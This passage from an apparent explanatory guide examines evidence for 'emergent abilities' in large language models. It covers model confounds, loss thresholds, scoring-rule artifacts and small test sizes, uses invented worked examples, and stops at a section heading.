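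*Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, Microsoft's notice about models it offered through its cloud service, gives the same dates. It also lists the three smaller models under GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 under GPT-3.5, a later series. The most important difference is that text-davinci-002 builds on code-davinci-002, a model for completing program code, according to *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), which refers to OpenAI's index of its models.

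The fine-tuning method was probably a smaller difference. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the instruction-following models in its paid service used a "similar but slightly different" method to the one in its InstructGPT paper. The post applies this to both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002.

Code-davinci-002 is also the model that Wei, Wang and colleagues tested separately under the name Codex. Their GPT 175B and Codex results, two of the most impressive in the experiment, therefore come from closely related models and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Training on code could also be a cause of the gains. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* cites several studies that suggest this. It proposes that programs may resemble worked solutions because both proceed step by step, but it calls the exact cause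 "still elusive".

Writing out steps lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT model's score on GSM8K and raised the 175-billion-parameter model's, but the larger model also had newer data and a different starting point, which considerably weakens the GPT evidence. The best interval for where chain-of-thought prompting starts to help on these problems comes from PaLM, between 8 and 62 billion parameters, because the models at those two sizes were trained on the same amount of text.

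The same substitution affects another row in the survey. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples and added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. This raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. One of their size comparisons used the same four models as the chain-of-thought experiment, although they acknowledge in a footnote that the largest had newer fine-tuning data. The survey lists the result as a GPT-3 ability at 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the training compute of the original 2020 GPT-3.

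A fairer comparison was possible because OpenAI also offered text-davinci-001, the large model from the same series as the smaller ones. *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022), a study of social bias, used only this series in its comparison by size so that the instruction tuning would be the same. On BBQ, a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes, step-by-step prompting raised the scores of text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 by 15 and 21 points and lowered that of text-davinci-001 by 5. The effect therefore changed direction between the two larger models even with similar tuning. But the change was the opposite of the one for maths, so the result does not support the GPT threshold on GSM8K.

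### Parameters or compute on the horizontal axis

Gopher and Chinchilla come closest to separating the effect of parameters from the effect of compute. DeepMind trained both, and the largest models used almost the same compute, but the largest Chinchilla model had a quarter as many parameters as the largest Gopher model and was trained on four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
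|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 199 billion | 0.08 × 10^23 | around chance |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 300 billion | 0.13 × 10^23 | around chance |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | well above chance |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | well above chance |

With parameters on the horizontal axis, the two families rise above chance at different places, 70 and 280 billion. With compute on the axis, both rise at about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This match comes from how DeepMind chose its models, so it doesn't show that compute is what matters. DeepMind gave the largest model in each family about the same compute, and both families have a very wide gap below that model. The table is therefore consistent with a threshold of either 50 billion parameters or 10^23 FLOP.

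The comparison does show that a model doesn't need 280 billion parameters to do well on MMLU. Testing whether compute is the better measure would require models of the same size trained for different lengths of time, with results from before and after the capability appeared.

Wei, Tay and colleagues also plotted the MMLU scores against perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so it measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of its parameter count or training tokens. The plot looked much like the one for compute because compute and perplexity are closely correlated for Gopher and Chinchilla. The researchers warned that the correlation might not last, since a model that can look things up in a database, for instance, might predict text well with less training.

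### A threshold in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ran the kind of experiment that the 2022 comparisons lacked. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). They trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets, which gave them results for many combinations of size and training length.

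The scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against pretraining loss. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one trained for a short time if the two had the same loss. In a second experiment, Du and colleagues trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and the results again largely fell on shared curves.

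On eight datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 (a typical probability of about 11% for the correct next token) and then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. None of the 28 smaller runs rose clearly above chance on any of these four.

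The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, well below the claimed threshold of 100 billion. Two of the survey's best-known examples, MMLU and chain-of-thought prompting on maths problems, therefore appeared in models much smaller than those in its cluster. By the usual rule, training the 32-billion model took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as Gopher 280B. This is what one would expect if the 2022 thresholds reflected how well the models had learned to predict text, which depends on both size and data.

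Du and colleagues propose a new definition on this basis: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They also show how a fixed threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. Suppose the capability appears when loss falls below η. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which this happens:

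N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A developer who trains only a few model sizes sees failure below this N and success above it, and reports a threshold in parameters. But this N depends on the training set. For example, if α is 0.3 and η − L∞ is 0.5, using more or better text that lowers L∞ by 0.1 increases the difference to 0.6. The threshold size then falls by about 45%, although the capability still appears at the same loss.

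### Objections to the loss threshold

The 2.2 threshold does not carry over to other model families, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, but the first model's tokens average four characters and the second's average five. If the first has a loss of 2.2 per token, the second has a loss of 2.75, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on one public text and correcting for vocabulary size. Without a correction like this, one can't tell from a model's published loss whether it has passed the threshold.

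Du and colleagues checked their findings against Meta's LLaMA models, using curves from the original LLaMA paper. Most points for the four sizes, 7 to 65 billion parameters, followed a common trend, but early in training the largest model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspected that smoothing in the published curves had distorted the early points, but they had no saved copies of the model to test. The LLaMA curves covered six question-answering and commonsense tasks, where scores improve steadily, so this check supports the common trend more than the threshold at a loss of 2.2.

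The four tasks that share a threshold are not four independent cases, because two are the same maths problems in different languages and the other two are both collections of exam questions. Du and colleagues guess that these four behave differently from the other eight because they are harder, but they don't test this. They do test whether all-or-nothing scoring created the flat stretch. When they rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the right answer, the change at 2.2 remained.

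A more basic problem with pretraining loss is that it averages over all kinds of text, while a task depends on how well the model predicts a few particular answers. Two models could have the same average loss, one because it is good at code and the other because it is good at fiction, and they would presumably not do equally well at maths. Du and colleagues held the training text constant, so their experiment couldn't reveal such a difference, but they cite earlier work in which low perplexity did not always bring good few-shot performance when the training text changed. Instruction tuning can also raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K after pretraining, so even an exact pretraining loss for a model like text-davinci-002 would not reflect all of its training.

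Loss is still the best of the three axes for comparing models that share a tokenizer and training text, because it reflects both model size and training length. No single number is enough to compare models from different families.

### Total and active parameters

Counting parameters is harder for mixture-of-experts models, which now include many of the largest open models. In these models, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count covers all the experts, while compute depends only on the parameters active for a given token.

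Trinity Large, a recent open model, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Training it takes about 6 × 13 billion = 7.8 × 10^10 operations per token, while a dense model with 400 billion parameters would need 2.4 × 10^12, about 31 times as many. Trinity Large would therefore need about 1.3 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, the compute that the survey associates with chain-of-thought prompting, while the dense model would need 42 billion.

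A threshold of "100 billion parameters" is ambiguous for a model like Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total but uses only 13 billion for each token. If it solves a problem, the result is consistent with the threshold by the total count but contradicts it by the active count. The active count alone is inadequate because different tokens use different experts, which together can store more than any 13 billion parameters could. The thresholds reported in 2022 came almost entirely from dense models, for which the two counts are the same, so they don't establish which count to use.

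Plotting performance against pretraining loss doesn't settle how to compare dense and mixture-of-experts models either. Du and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, and they cite an earlier finding that the two kinds can perform differently after fine-tuning even when their pretraining loss is the same. A fair comparison therefore has to include total parameters, active parameters and training tokens for each model, and anyone claiming that a capability needs "over 100 billion parameters" has to specify whether they mean total or active parameters.

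## Check the scoring rule

Even when models differ only in size and the sizes are closely spaced, the scoring rule can produce a jump. Most of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench come from two scoring rules. Exact match gives 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Neither rule gives partial credit, so a model can improve a lot before its score changes.

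Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this explains many of the reported thresholds. One can test the idea on any published jump by rescoring the original outputs with a rule that gives partial credit.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from the cross-entropy loss per token on the task. Suppose that it falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

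Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Since the loss on a token is −log p, the probability of getting one token right is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

An answer of L tokens scores 1 under exact match only if all L tokens are right. If each token succeeds or fails independently of the others, the probability of this is p multiplied by itself L times:

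accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

By contrast, the expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p(N)), which grows only in proportion to the answer's length.

This invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. The loss is 1.0 at 1 billion parameters and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of model size, so a model 100 times larger has a tenth of the loss. Each answer has 20 tokens.

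| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of a correct token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | about 0% | 12.6 |
| 3 billion | 0.58 | 56% | 0.001% | 8.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 0.18% | 5.4 |
| 30 billion | 0.18 | 83% | 2.6% | 3.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 13.5% | 1.9 |
| 300 billion | 0.06 | 94% | 31.5% | 1.1 |

The number of wrong tokens had already fallen from 12.6 to 5.4 by 10 billion parameters. Someone who looked only at exact match would miss this improvement and conclude that the capability is missing at 10 billion and present at 100 billion.

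The threshold also rises with the length of the answer. Exact match reaches 10% when L × loss equals 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, which in this example happens at (L / 2.3)² billion parameters. For the same models, the threshold is therefore about 5 billion parameters with 5-token answers, 75 billion with 20 tokens, and 470 billion with 50. Two real thresholds in the 2022 survey differ in the same direction. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and subtraction, and 175 billion for four and five digits.

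On a logarithmic size axis, increasing the answer length L shifts the whole accuracy curve toward larger models without making it steeper. For any length in the example, accuracy rises from 1% to 10% with a fourfold increase in model size, and reaches 50% with a further elevenfold increase. This rise is quick but gradual, and it looks sudden mainly when a developer's next model is ten or more times larger. That is why Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as a contributing cause, along with the scoring rule and tests with too few questions to measure very low scores.

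The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the loss from a published score. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. For any value of L, this means the loss on the answer tokens fell about elevenfold while the model grew about thirteenfold. In the invented example, the same growth would cut the loss less than fourfold. So exact match may explain why the score stayed near zero for so long, but the models must also have been getting better at addition very fast, even if the loss fell smoothly.

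### Where the formula is only approximate

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The assumption can greatly affect the exact-match score. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right in answers of 20 tokens. If errors are independent, only 12% of answers are fully correct. If errors always occur together, so that an answer is either perfect or wrong in every token, 90% are fully correct. Both cases average two wrong tokens per answer. With perfectly clustered errors, exact match would rise as gradually as token accuracy, so it could not produce an artificial jump.

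Real errors probably lie somewhere in between. In addition, for example, a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits at once.

Averaging over questions of different difficulty causes a similar problem. Suppose the average loss is 0.1 per token, but half the questions have a loss of 0 and the other half 0.2. The formula predicts 13.5% exact match for answers of 20 tokens. The true figure is about 51%, because the model gets every easy question right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises researchers to separate questions by difficulty and replace exact match with a continuous score before claiming emergence.

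How the model picks its tokens also affects how steeply scores rise. The formula gives the chance of success if the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Researchers often use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable token. A correct token then goes from never appearing to always appearing once its probability exceeds that of every other token. This sudden step could account for part of the steepness in GPT-3's addition scores, because under greedy decoding the loss would not have to fall elevenfold to produce them.

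### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on models they could query themselves. They asked OpenAI's GPT models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits.

They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On this measure, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. The effect of answer length also matched the theory. As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically, as it should if token errors are nearly independent, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This supports the independence assumption better than the general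 resemblance between curves does, because it tests a specific prediction.

The experiment's weakness is that it tested too few models. OpenAI offered only four sizes at the time: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the results can't show whether performance rose gradually or abruptly between those two, whatever the scoring rule. They do show that answers improved with size among the smaller models, which exact match had hidden.

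Giving partial credit also requires deciding which mistakes are small. Koyejo, one of the three authors, told Quanta Magazine that the approach measures how well the model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third (*How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*). The article's example is 100 plus 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. If each digit is one token, 376 and 978 are both one replacement away from the correct answer, 378, though 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600. Edit distance measures how much of the answer string is correct, which may not be what matters to someone doing arithmetic.

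### An elbow in the loss

Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered the same explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. LaMDA's loss fell before its scores rose on six BIG-Bench tasks. Three of those tasks required the model to write an answer: modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words.

On these three tasks, Wei, Tay and colleagues also noticed an "elbow" in the loss, which fell slowly among the small models and then faster from about the size at which accuracy began to rise sharply. Exact match cannot have caused this, because loss falls with every increase in the probability of the right answer. A single power law does not predict an elbow either. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a rival theory in which the power law itself breaks at some size, which would make the jump real. They accept that some emergent abilities might arise this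 way and others from the scoring rule.

Wei, Tay and colleagues also tried scoring rules that give partial credit. They plotted LaMDA's performance on three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers under every rule the benchmark provided, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a model's text with reference answers. Performance on all three tasks jumped under every rule. The researchers left out word unscrambling because credit for partly matching words makes no sense when the task is to produce one particular word.

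Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a rule can give partial credit and still be sharp. For runs of one, two, three and four consecutive tokens, BLEU calculates the proportion in the output that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, so a single zero makes the score zero. They give the example of a three-word output that exactly matches its three-word reference but scores 0 because neither contains a run of four. In simulations with ROUGE-L-Sum, the version of ROUGE used in BIG-Bench, the score fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, such as from 5% to 10%.

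This reply weakens the 2022 result but does not refute it. If errors are independent, a run of n tokens is right with probability p^n, so the geometric mean BLEU takes over runs of one to four tokens is roughly p^2.5. For the invented models above, that gives about 8% at 1 billion parameters, 45% at 10 billion and 78% at 100 billion. BLEU distorts the curve far less than exact match does on a 20-token answer, and would have shown most of the improvement below 10 billion parameters. A curve that stays flat under BLEU on long answers is therefore hard to explain by the scoring rule alone. The reply covers ROUGE and BLEU but not BLEURT.

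### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the model has to get only one choice right, so errors can't multiply over a long chain of tokens. Wei, Tay and colleagues made this point in 2022, noting that many of their examples, including MMLU, were classification tasks. The critics answer that multiple-choice grade has a sudden step instead. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30%, its closest rival 32%, and two other options 19% each. It scores 0. If the first two probabilities change places, it scores 1, although each has moved by only two percentage points.

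The Brier score, a rule from weather forecasting, avoids the step. For each question, it is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. In the example above, the swap changes the Brier score only from 0.66 to 0.62.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested LaMDA, whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. They chose tasks on which its score had jumped under multiple-choice grade and plotted its Brier score on the same tasks, and the jumps disappeared. This test is closer to the original evidence than the GPT-3 experiment because LaMDA is one of the model families in which researchers had claimed emergence.

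A step on each question does not by itself make the average score jump, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case using a hidden continuous score Z and a pass mark τ. The reported score is the proportion of cases in which Z is above τ. Suppose Z follows a bell curve across questions, and its average rises smoothly from 0.2 below the pass mark to 0.2 above it. If the questions differ little, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the proportion passed rises from almost zero to almost 100%. If they differ a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it rises only from 34% to 66%. Multiple-choice grade therefore produces a sharp jump in the average only when the model starts passing most questions at about the same size, and that coincidence would be worth explaining.

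Smooth curves need the same scrutiny as jumps. On the three multiple-choice tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues examined, the average loss fell for both the right and wrong options as models grew. They explain that this can happen, even though the probabilities must add up to 1, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose one model gives the correct option 99% on half of a set of two-option questions and 1% on the other half, while another gives it 50% every time. Both are right about half the time, the second by guessing. Yet the second model has a lower average loss on the correct option (0.69 against 2.3) and a better Brier score (0.5 against 0.98). It is less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

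The loss can therefore fall among small models even if they aren't acquiring the capability. A better sign is the gap between the losses on correct and incorrect options, which shows whether the model can tell them apart. On all three tasks, Wei, Tay and colleagues found that the two losses separated only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose substantially. One task had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy, but the result is evidence of a real change that may not show in smooth scores.

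Du and colleagues found a threshold in loss on MMLU and C-Eval that also remained when they used the Brier score. Above that loss, the models did no better than 0.75, the Brier score for giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise argues that the debate should focus on how a score compares with the task's baseline, not merely on whether the score is continuous. A Brier score that improves smoothly from 1.2 to 0.8 on four-option questions is still worse than the baseline of 0.75.

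### Counting jumps across BIG-Bench

Rescoring a few tasks doesn't show how common artificial jumps are, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked across all of BIG-Bench, where each result combines a task, a model family and a scoring rule. They reasoned that if the capability itself appears suddenly, the jump should be visible under every reasonable rule.

To find candidates automatically, they used a measure from the original BIG-Bench paper called the emergence score. List the scores in order of model size, and call the difference between each score and the one before it a step. Then

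emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest. A model family with scores of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 40 has steps of 0, 1, 1 and 37. The squared steps are 0, 1, 1 and 1,369, with a median of 1, so the emergence score is 39 / √1 = 39. A family with scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 has four equal steps of 10, so its emergence score is 40 / √100 = 4. The two families improve by almost the same amount, but the first has a higher emergence score because nearly all of its improvement comes in one step.

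The measure uses the models' sizes only to put them in order, so a steady trend can look like a jump when the last model is far larger than the rest. It also fails when the jump is clearest. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 40 have a median step of zero, so the formula divides by zero. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high value of the measure only as a hint.

At most five of the 39 scoring rules that BIG-Bench's task authors preferred gave high emergence scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent tasks. Those tasks used only four of the 39 rules, and more than 92% of the tasks used either multiple-choice grade or exact match.

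The 92% figure needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two rules. If that share were also 92%, jumps would be no more common under them than under the other rules. A better test compares scores for the same task and model family under several rules. BIG-Bench often provides these scores, and Schaeffer and colleagues take the lack of jumps under its other rules as evidence for their view. The earlier result with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT is evidence against that view for three tasks.

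"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that some jumps may be due to chance, because so many results were searched. It estimates that at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families give around a million combinations. Multiplying the three figures gives only 88,000, but that is still enough for a few curves to rise suddenly by chance, and a list of jumps is bound to include them.

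### Making jumps on purpose

If a scoring rule can create a jump, it should be possible to create one where nobody had reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with small image-processing networks.

Researchers trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then measured the proportion of photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, the networks suddenly seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images.

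Two other experiments used a scoring rule similar to exact match. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when the researchers scored each image separately, but the same networks showed a sharp rise when they had to classify a whole set correctly to score anything. A family of networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same pattern when the researchers scored it both ways.

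This proves that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump that looks like the published ones, but not that scoring rules caused those jumps. Because the researchers chose the cutoffs to get the effect, it also doesn't show how often the effect happens by accident.

In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. They softened this to "possibly responsible for some" of the claimed abilities in the version published at NeurIPS later that year. Both versions state that language models may still have emergent abilities.

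*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, concludes that the scoring rule explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures. For example, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained on addition with different random seeds still fell into separate groups when scored with a continuous counterpart of exact match.

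Evidence of gradual improvement also comes from a much larger set of models. Berti and colleagues describe a re-analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, that covered 1,186 models on six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve tests showed a sharp transition. With that many models, there are few gaps between sizes where a jump could be missed. But the leaderboard mixes many model families, and if each had a sudden threshold at a different size, the combined trend could still look gradual.

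### When only the whole answer counts

Wei's main objection is that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. In the invented example, the 10-billion-parameter model is useless to someone who needs 20-token answers that are entirely correct, and the 100-billion-parameter model is occasionally useful. Partial credit shows that the smaller model had made progress toward correct answers, but doesn't make it any more useful to that person.

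Exact match is therefore the right rule for deciding whether a model can do a job, and a smoother rule is better for finding out whether the underlying change was sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best rule may depend on what people want, and say they know of no research on whether human judgements of quality have thresholds. Readers told that "the capability appears at 100 billion parameters" should ask which of the two questions the researchers meant to answer.

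The other major objection is about prediction. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's first reason for interest in emergence is that it can't easily be predicted by extending the curves of smaller models. Finding a smooth measure after the large model exists doesn't refute this. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the critics had not explained how to predict which measures would show abrupt improvement, or when, so "these abilities are still unpredictable".

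Even with the right smooth measure, predictions of exact match can be poor, because small errors in per-token accuracy compound over the length of the answer. Suppose a developer extends the trend in the invented example and predicts that the 100-billion-parameter model will get 88% of tokens right, when the true figure is 90.5%. For 20-token answers, the predicted exact match is 7.8% and the actual one is 13.5%. If the developer had predicted 93% of tokens, the exact-match forecast would have been 23%. An error of 2.5 percentage points in either direction makes the exact-match forecast wrong by nearly a factor of two. For multiple-choice tests, the developer would also have to predict how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

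Still, the smooth measure can give advance warning of success. A developer who had seen the expected number of wrong tokens fall from 12.6 to 5.4 would at least have known that success was coming, whereas one who had seen only exact-match scores of 0%, 0.001% and 0.18% would have had little reason to expect any at 100 billion parameters.

### Applying the check to chain-of-thought prompting

The critics' experiments covered plain arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images, but not chain-of-thought prompting, the best-known part of the 100-billion evidence. For chain-of-thought, the derivation should measure length in reasoning steps, not tokens, because the final answer to a GSM8K problem is usually a short number and the working can be written in many acceptable ways. If a problem takes four steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve about 6% of such problems. At 80% per step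 it will solve 41%, and at 90%, 66%. Part of the rise in GSM8K scores could therefore come from steady improvement in per-step accuracy.

Wei, Tay and colleagues concede that marking only the final answer may hide such progress, but object that this doesn't explain why the quality of the steps themselves rises suddenly above chance. Settling the matter would require marking the working of both small and large models. Wei, Wang and colleagues did only part of this. They read 50 of LaMDA 137B's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a slip such as a calculation error or one missing step, and the rest seriously wrong. LaMDA 137B solved 14.3% of the problems, so if those 50 were typical, it got about 54% either right or nearly right. For the smaller models, the researchers report only an impression that the working was fluent but illogical. Without comparable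 marks for LaMDA 8B, we can't tell whether partial credit would flatten the curve.

Having a program redo the calculations is a limited form of partial credit, because arithmetic slips no longer count against the model. Most of the difference between models remained in that version of the experiment. UL2 20B solved 6.9% of the GSM8K problems, LaMDA 137B 17.8%, GPT 175B 49.6% and PaLM 540B 58.6%. These models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that strict marking of arithmetic wasn't what kept UL2's score low.

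The critics' argument may also apply less to chain-of-thought prompting than to addition, because the reported threshold is the point at which one prompt overtakes another. On GSM8K, LaMDA 8B did better with standard prompting and LaMDA 68B with chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers marked the final answers the same way under both prompts. Raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the same power can widen or narrow the gap between them, but the higher number stays higher. More lenient marking of the final number would therefore probably change how steep the gain looks, but not which prompt scores higher. Exceptions are possible because the scores are averages over many questions.

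A marking error could change which prompt scores higher if it affects one prompt more than the other. Extracting the final answer from a long piece of working can introduce such an error.

### Answers that nobody could read

A standard prompt calls for an immediate answer, whereas chain-of-thought prompting requires the model to write its working, stop, and state an answer that the marking program can find. Wei, Wang and colleagues noticed that small models often failed to do this because they repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion. These outputs count as wrong, just as mistakes in reasoning do.

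The clearest signs are in AQuA, the algebra test. It has five options per question, so guessing would score about 20%.

| Model | Standard | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 350M | 18.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT 1.3B | 12.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT 6.7B | 15.4 | 13.4 |
| LaMDA 420M | 23.5 | 8.3 |
| LaMDA 2B | 22.9 | 17.7 |
| LaMDA 8B | 22.8 | 18.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| LaMDA 137B | 25.5 | 20.6 |

Three small models scored between 4% and 9% with chain-of-thought prompting, much worse than a model that always answered "A". Poor algebra alone can hardly explain this, because random guessing should still be right about one time in five. If 20% of their readable answers were correct, GPT 1.3B gave a readable answer to only about a fifth of the questions, and the other two models to about two-fifths.

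The LaMDA scores for chain-of-thought prompting rise with every increase in model size, from 8.3% to 20.6%, but they only reach the chance level. They therefore give no evidence that even the largest LaMDA model could do the algebra this way. The models may just have become better at finishing their answers, which can look like a capability developing with scale on a graph.

Unreadable answers can also make chain-of-thought prompting look helpful. On the test of whether sports sentences are plausible, GPT 1.3B scored 0.0% with standard prompting and 26.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, an apparent gain that still left it far below the 50% expected from guessing. The zero almost certainly means that the model wasn't giving answers in the expected form, since getting every yes-or-no question wrong would require distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On StrategyQA, another set of yes-or-no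 questions, GPT 350M fell from 20.6% with standard prompting to 0.9% with chain-of-thought prompting.

The problem is harder to spot on GSM8K. The answers are free-form numbers and chance is close to zero, so a low score looks the same whether the model reasoned badly or failed to finish. LaMDA 8B's drop from 3.2% to 1.6% could come from either or both. One part of the 100-billion claim, that writing out steps harms small models, relies on differences of this size.

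Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure by reporting the share of outputs with no readable answer at each model size. Scoring only the readable outputs could inflate a model's score, because it may finish the easy problems but fail to reach an answer on the hard ones. On multiple-choice tests, researchers can get an answer to every question by adding the words "The answer is" after the model's working and comparing the probabilities it gives to the options. If small models then return to chance level, chain-of-thought prompting had made them worse at stating an answer, not at solving the problems.

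## Check how many test questions there were

A model that scores zero on a test may still be able to answer some questions of that kind. With n questions, the smallest score above zero is 1/n, so a test of 32 questions can't give a score between 0% and 3.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the test's resolution and compare it to flipping a coin. After two flips, the share of heads can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, whatever the coin's true bias.

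### When zero means little

If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its chance of getting all n questions wrong is (1 − p)^n. The 10-billion-parameter model in the invented example from the check on scoring rules has a true exact-match rate of 0.18%, so it has a 94% chance of scoring zero on 32 questions and a 17% chance on 1,000. Researchers would need about 1,700 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

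The same formula gives an upper bound on p after a score of zero. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model gets none of 32 questions right, its true success rate could be as high as 9%, but if it gets none of 1,000 right, the rate is probably below 0.3%.

A short test can therefore turn a slow rise into a flat line followed by a jump. This is what would happen to the whole invented family:

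| Parameters | True exact match | Chance of zero on 32 questions | Chance of zero on 1,000 questions | Most likely score on 32 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | about 0% | over 99% | over 99% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 0.001% | over 99% | 99% | 0% |
| 10 billion | 0.18% | 94% | 17% | 0% |
| 30 billion | 2.6% | 43% | about 0% | 0% |
| 100 billion | 13.5% | 1% | about 0% | 12.5% |
| 300 billion | 31.5% | about 0% | about 0% | 31% |

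A test with 32 questions would most likely produce four zeros in a row and then a sudden success at 100 billion parameters. If the test had 1,000 questions, the 30-billion-parameter model would get about 26 right, and the reported threshold would fall to 30 billion or lower.

This doesn't explain every jump. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems for each of GPT-3's arithmetic tasks, so the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8% on three-digit addition has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The standard error is the typical error from using only a sample of questions. The rise from 8% to 80% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

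### Multiple choice needs even more questions

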